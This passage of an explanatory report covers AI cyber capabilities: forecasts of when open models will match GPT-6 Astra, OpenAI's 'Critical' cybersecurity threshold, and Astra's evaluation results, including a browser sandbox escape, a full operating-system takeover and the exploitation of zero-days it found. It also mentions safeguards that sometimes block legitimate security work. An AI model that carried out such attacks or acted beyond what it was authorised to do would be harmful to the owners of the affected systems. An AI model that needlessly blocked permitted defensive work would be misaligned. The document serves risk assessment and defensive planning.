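Haigh also forecast that open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's would probably appear during 2027. He based this on AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, which he gave as four to six months. AISI's published range of four to seven months also points to 2027. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities on 1 September 2026, so an open model would match it between January and April 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so an open model would match it between March and June.

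These dates assume that the lag stays the same, and AISI had warned that it might not. The month-by-month dates therefore have little room for error, but the forecast of "during 2027" has plenty, because an open model would still match GPT-6 Astra before the end of 2027 even if the lag doubled to 14 months.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI uses cyber tests to decide what protection a model needs. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out in September:

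- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32%. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had found during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also built a complete attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, and another that took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

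That seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", or the experts' help may explain the different results. OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts steered the model, which matters because the first condition rules out human intervention. Meeting either condition is enough, and Zero Energy is closer to the second, since AISI gave the agents only a goal. Zero Energy is one small network with several protections missing, but it had stronger security than many real companies.

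Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It initially limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to more defenders. OpenAI itself then judged that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

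The argument for acting on the scores is mainly about timing. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers have something similar without safeguards. A few months is a short time to replace old systems or set up a monitoring team. Proof that attackers are using a new ability comes only after they have used it, and may never come if the AI leaves no trace.

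Most of the recommended measures also work against human attackers, so they can be worth the money even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. Changing default passwords on internet-facing systems, for example, is justified whatever AISI's latest scores are. A measure that costs £50,000 a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a £1 million attack by five percentage points.

The case for caution is stronger where a measure is expensive or gets in the way of defenders. OpenAI admits that its safeguards will sometimes slow or block legitimate security work. That could prevent discoveries like the one in AISI's cloud exercise, where a model used the same skills that worry AISI to find a serious flaw in the institute's own platform before an attacker did. There is also no good estimate of how much a given rise in scores adds to the number of successful attacks, and the NCSC's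 annual figures give reason not to assume one.

The evidence is good enough to justify the NCSC's advice, which costs fairly little to follow and doesn't depend on exact numbers. It gives much weaker support for predicting how much damage AI will do in 2027. Restricting access to a closed model can delay most attackers only until an open model catches up. If AISI's estimate of that lag holds, the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra would give defenders until between January and April 2027.
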